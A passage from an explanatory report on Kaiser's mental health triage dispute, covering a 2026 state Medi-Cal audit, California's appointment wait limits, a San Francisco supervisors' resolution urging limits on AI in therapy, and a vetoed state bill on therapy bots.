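A second state agency, the California Department of Health Care Services, has examined Kaiser more recently. Its *Report on the Medical Audit of Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc* (2026) is of limited use in this dispute because it covers only members of Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. Kaiser had about 1.24 million of these members at the end of 2025, including some 536,000 in Northern California.

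The auditors reported no problems with Kaiser's provider network or access to care between November 2024 and December 2025. In this category, they sampled claims for emergency services, family planning and transport. They also checked 10 records of behavioral health treatment to see whether Kaiser had coordinated the care properly. Neither sample covered how Kaiser screens people who ask for a therapist, and none of the audit's findings concerned AI or mental health triage.

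The audit did find problems with decisions about whether to authorise medical services. In Northern California, Kaiser missed the 14-day deadline for six of the 32 requests the auditors sampled, and denied all six between 20 and 35 days after receiving them. Kaiser blamed a system problem that had stopped requests from reaching a physician. The delays occurred in ordinary utilization review and have no evident connection to the E-Visit.

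Kaiser says it now consistently meets California's timely-access law, according to KQED. The main limits for mental health care are:

| Type of appointment | Legal limit |
|---|---|
| Urgent, no prior authorisation needed | 48 hours |
| Urgent, prior authorisation needed | 96 hours |
| Non-urgent, with a therapist | 10 business days |
| Non-urgent, with a psychiatrist | 15 business days |
| Follow-up with a therapist during treatment | 10 business days after the last appointment |

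If the claim is true, Kaiser has made real progress since the 2022 strike, when the DMHC found that it had often missed the limits. KQED reported no figures to support the claim. Kaiser's earlier statement that members waited an average of six days for non-urgent appointments doesn't prove it, because some patients can wait too long even when the average is low. That statement also doesn't cover follow-up appointments, which matter most to people already in treatment.

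Kaiser could meet these limits without resolving the union's complaints about triage, because it could misclassify an urgent patient as routine and still see them within the routine limit. Kaiser must also keep the wait for telephone triage under 30 minutes. If representatives' calls do not count as triage, some patients may not speak to a qualified professional until their first appointment, and it is unclear how Kaiser would measure that wait.

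### The San Francisco hearing and resolution

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held its hearing on 21 July 2026, the day after the union filed its E-Visit complaint. Supervisor Chyanne Chen had called it after hearing from constituents, including Kaiser employees and patients. The board cannot enforce the state's triage law, but the city is a large Kaiser customer. The city, its school district and other public employers paid Kaiser $508 million in premiums the previous year, covering more than 39,000 employees and retirees.

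Therapists described the screening system and asked the supervisors to pressure Kaiser. Chen told CalMatters that she was "not against technology" but wanted to make sure Kaiser was not taking shortcuts with quality and safety.

Kaiser declined to attend the hearing, as it had a state legislative hearing the year before. Supervisor Rafael Mandelman said its absence suggested that the workers' account was "pretty accurate", according to KQED. The absence is weak evidence of that, since a company may have other reasons to avoid a public hearing during contract talks. But it meant that the supervisors could not question Kaiser about how the E-Visit works, and they heard the therapists' evidence without a detailed reply.

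Chen proposed a resolution urging Kaiser to accept contract language under which AI would help therapists and not replace them, and to drop a proposal that would let it refer more patients to outside companies. The board passed a resolution on 1 September. *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI* (Gokhale, 2026) described it as urging Kaiser to limit the use of AI in mental health services.

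The resolution puts political pressure on Kaiser but does not require it to change anything. The city would have more influence if it included similar conditions in its next agreement to buy coverage from Kaiser. Chen's proposal also focused on the labour contract, so Kaiser could accept the language she wanted on AI and still have unlicensed staff read the telephone script.

### The vetoed bill on AI in therapy

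In September, the governor vetoed Senate Bill 903, which covered therapy bots and the recording of therapy. The veto did not affect the triage rule or the software rule, so the DMHC can still apply both to Kaiser.

The veto matters more for Abridge. Kaiser says it already asks for consent, but the bill would have made asking a specific legal duty for therapy sessions.
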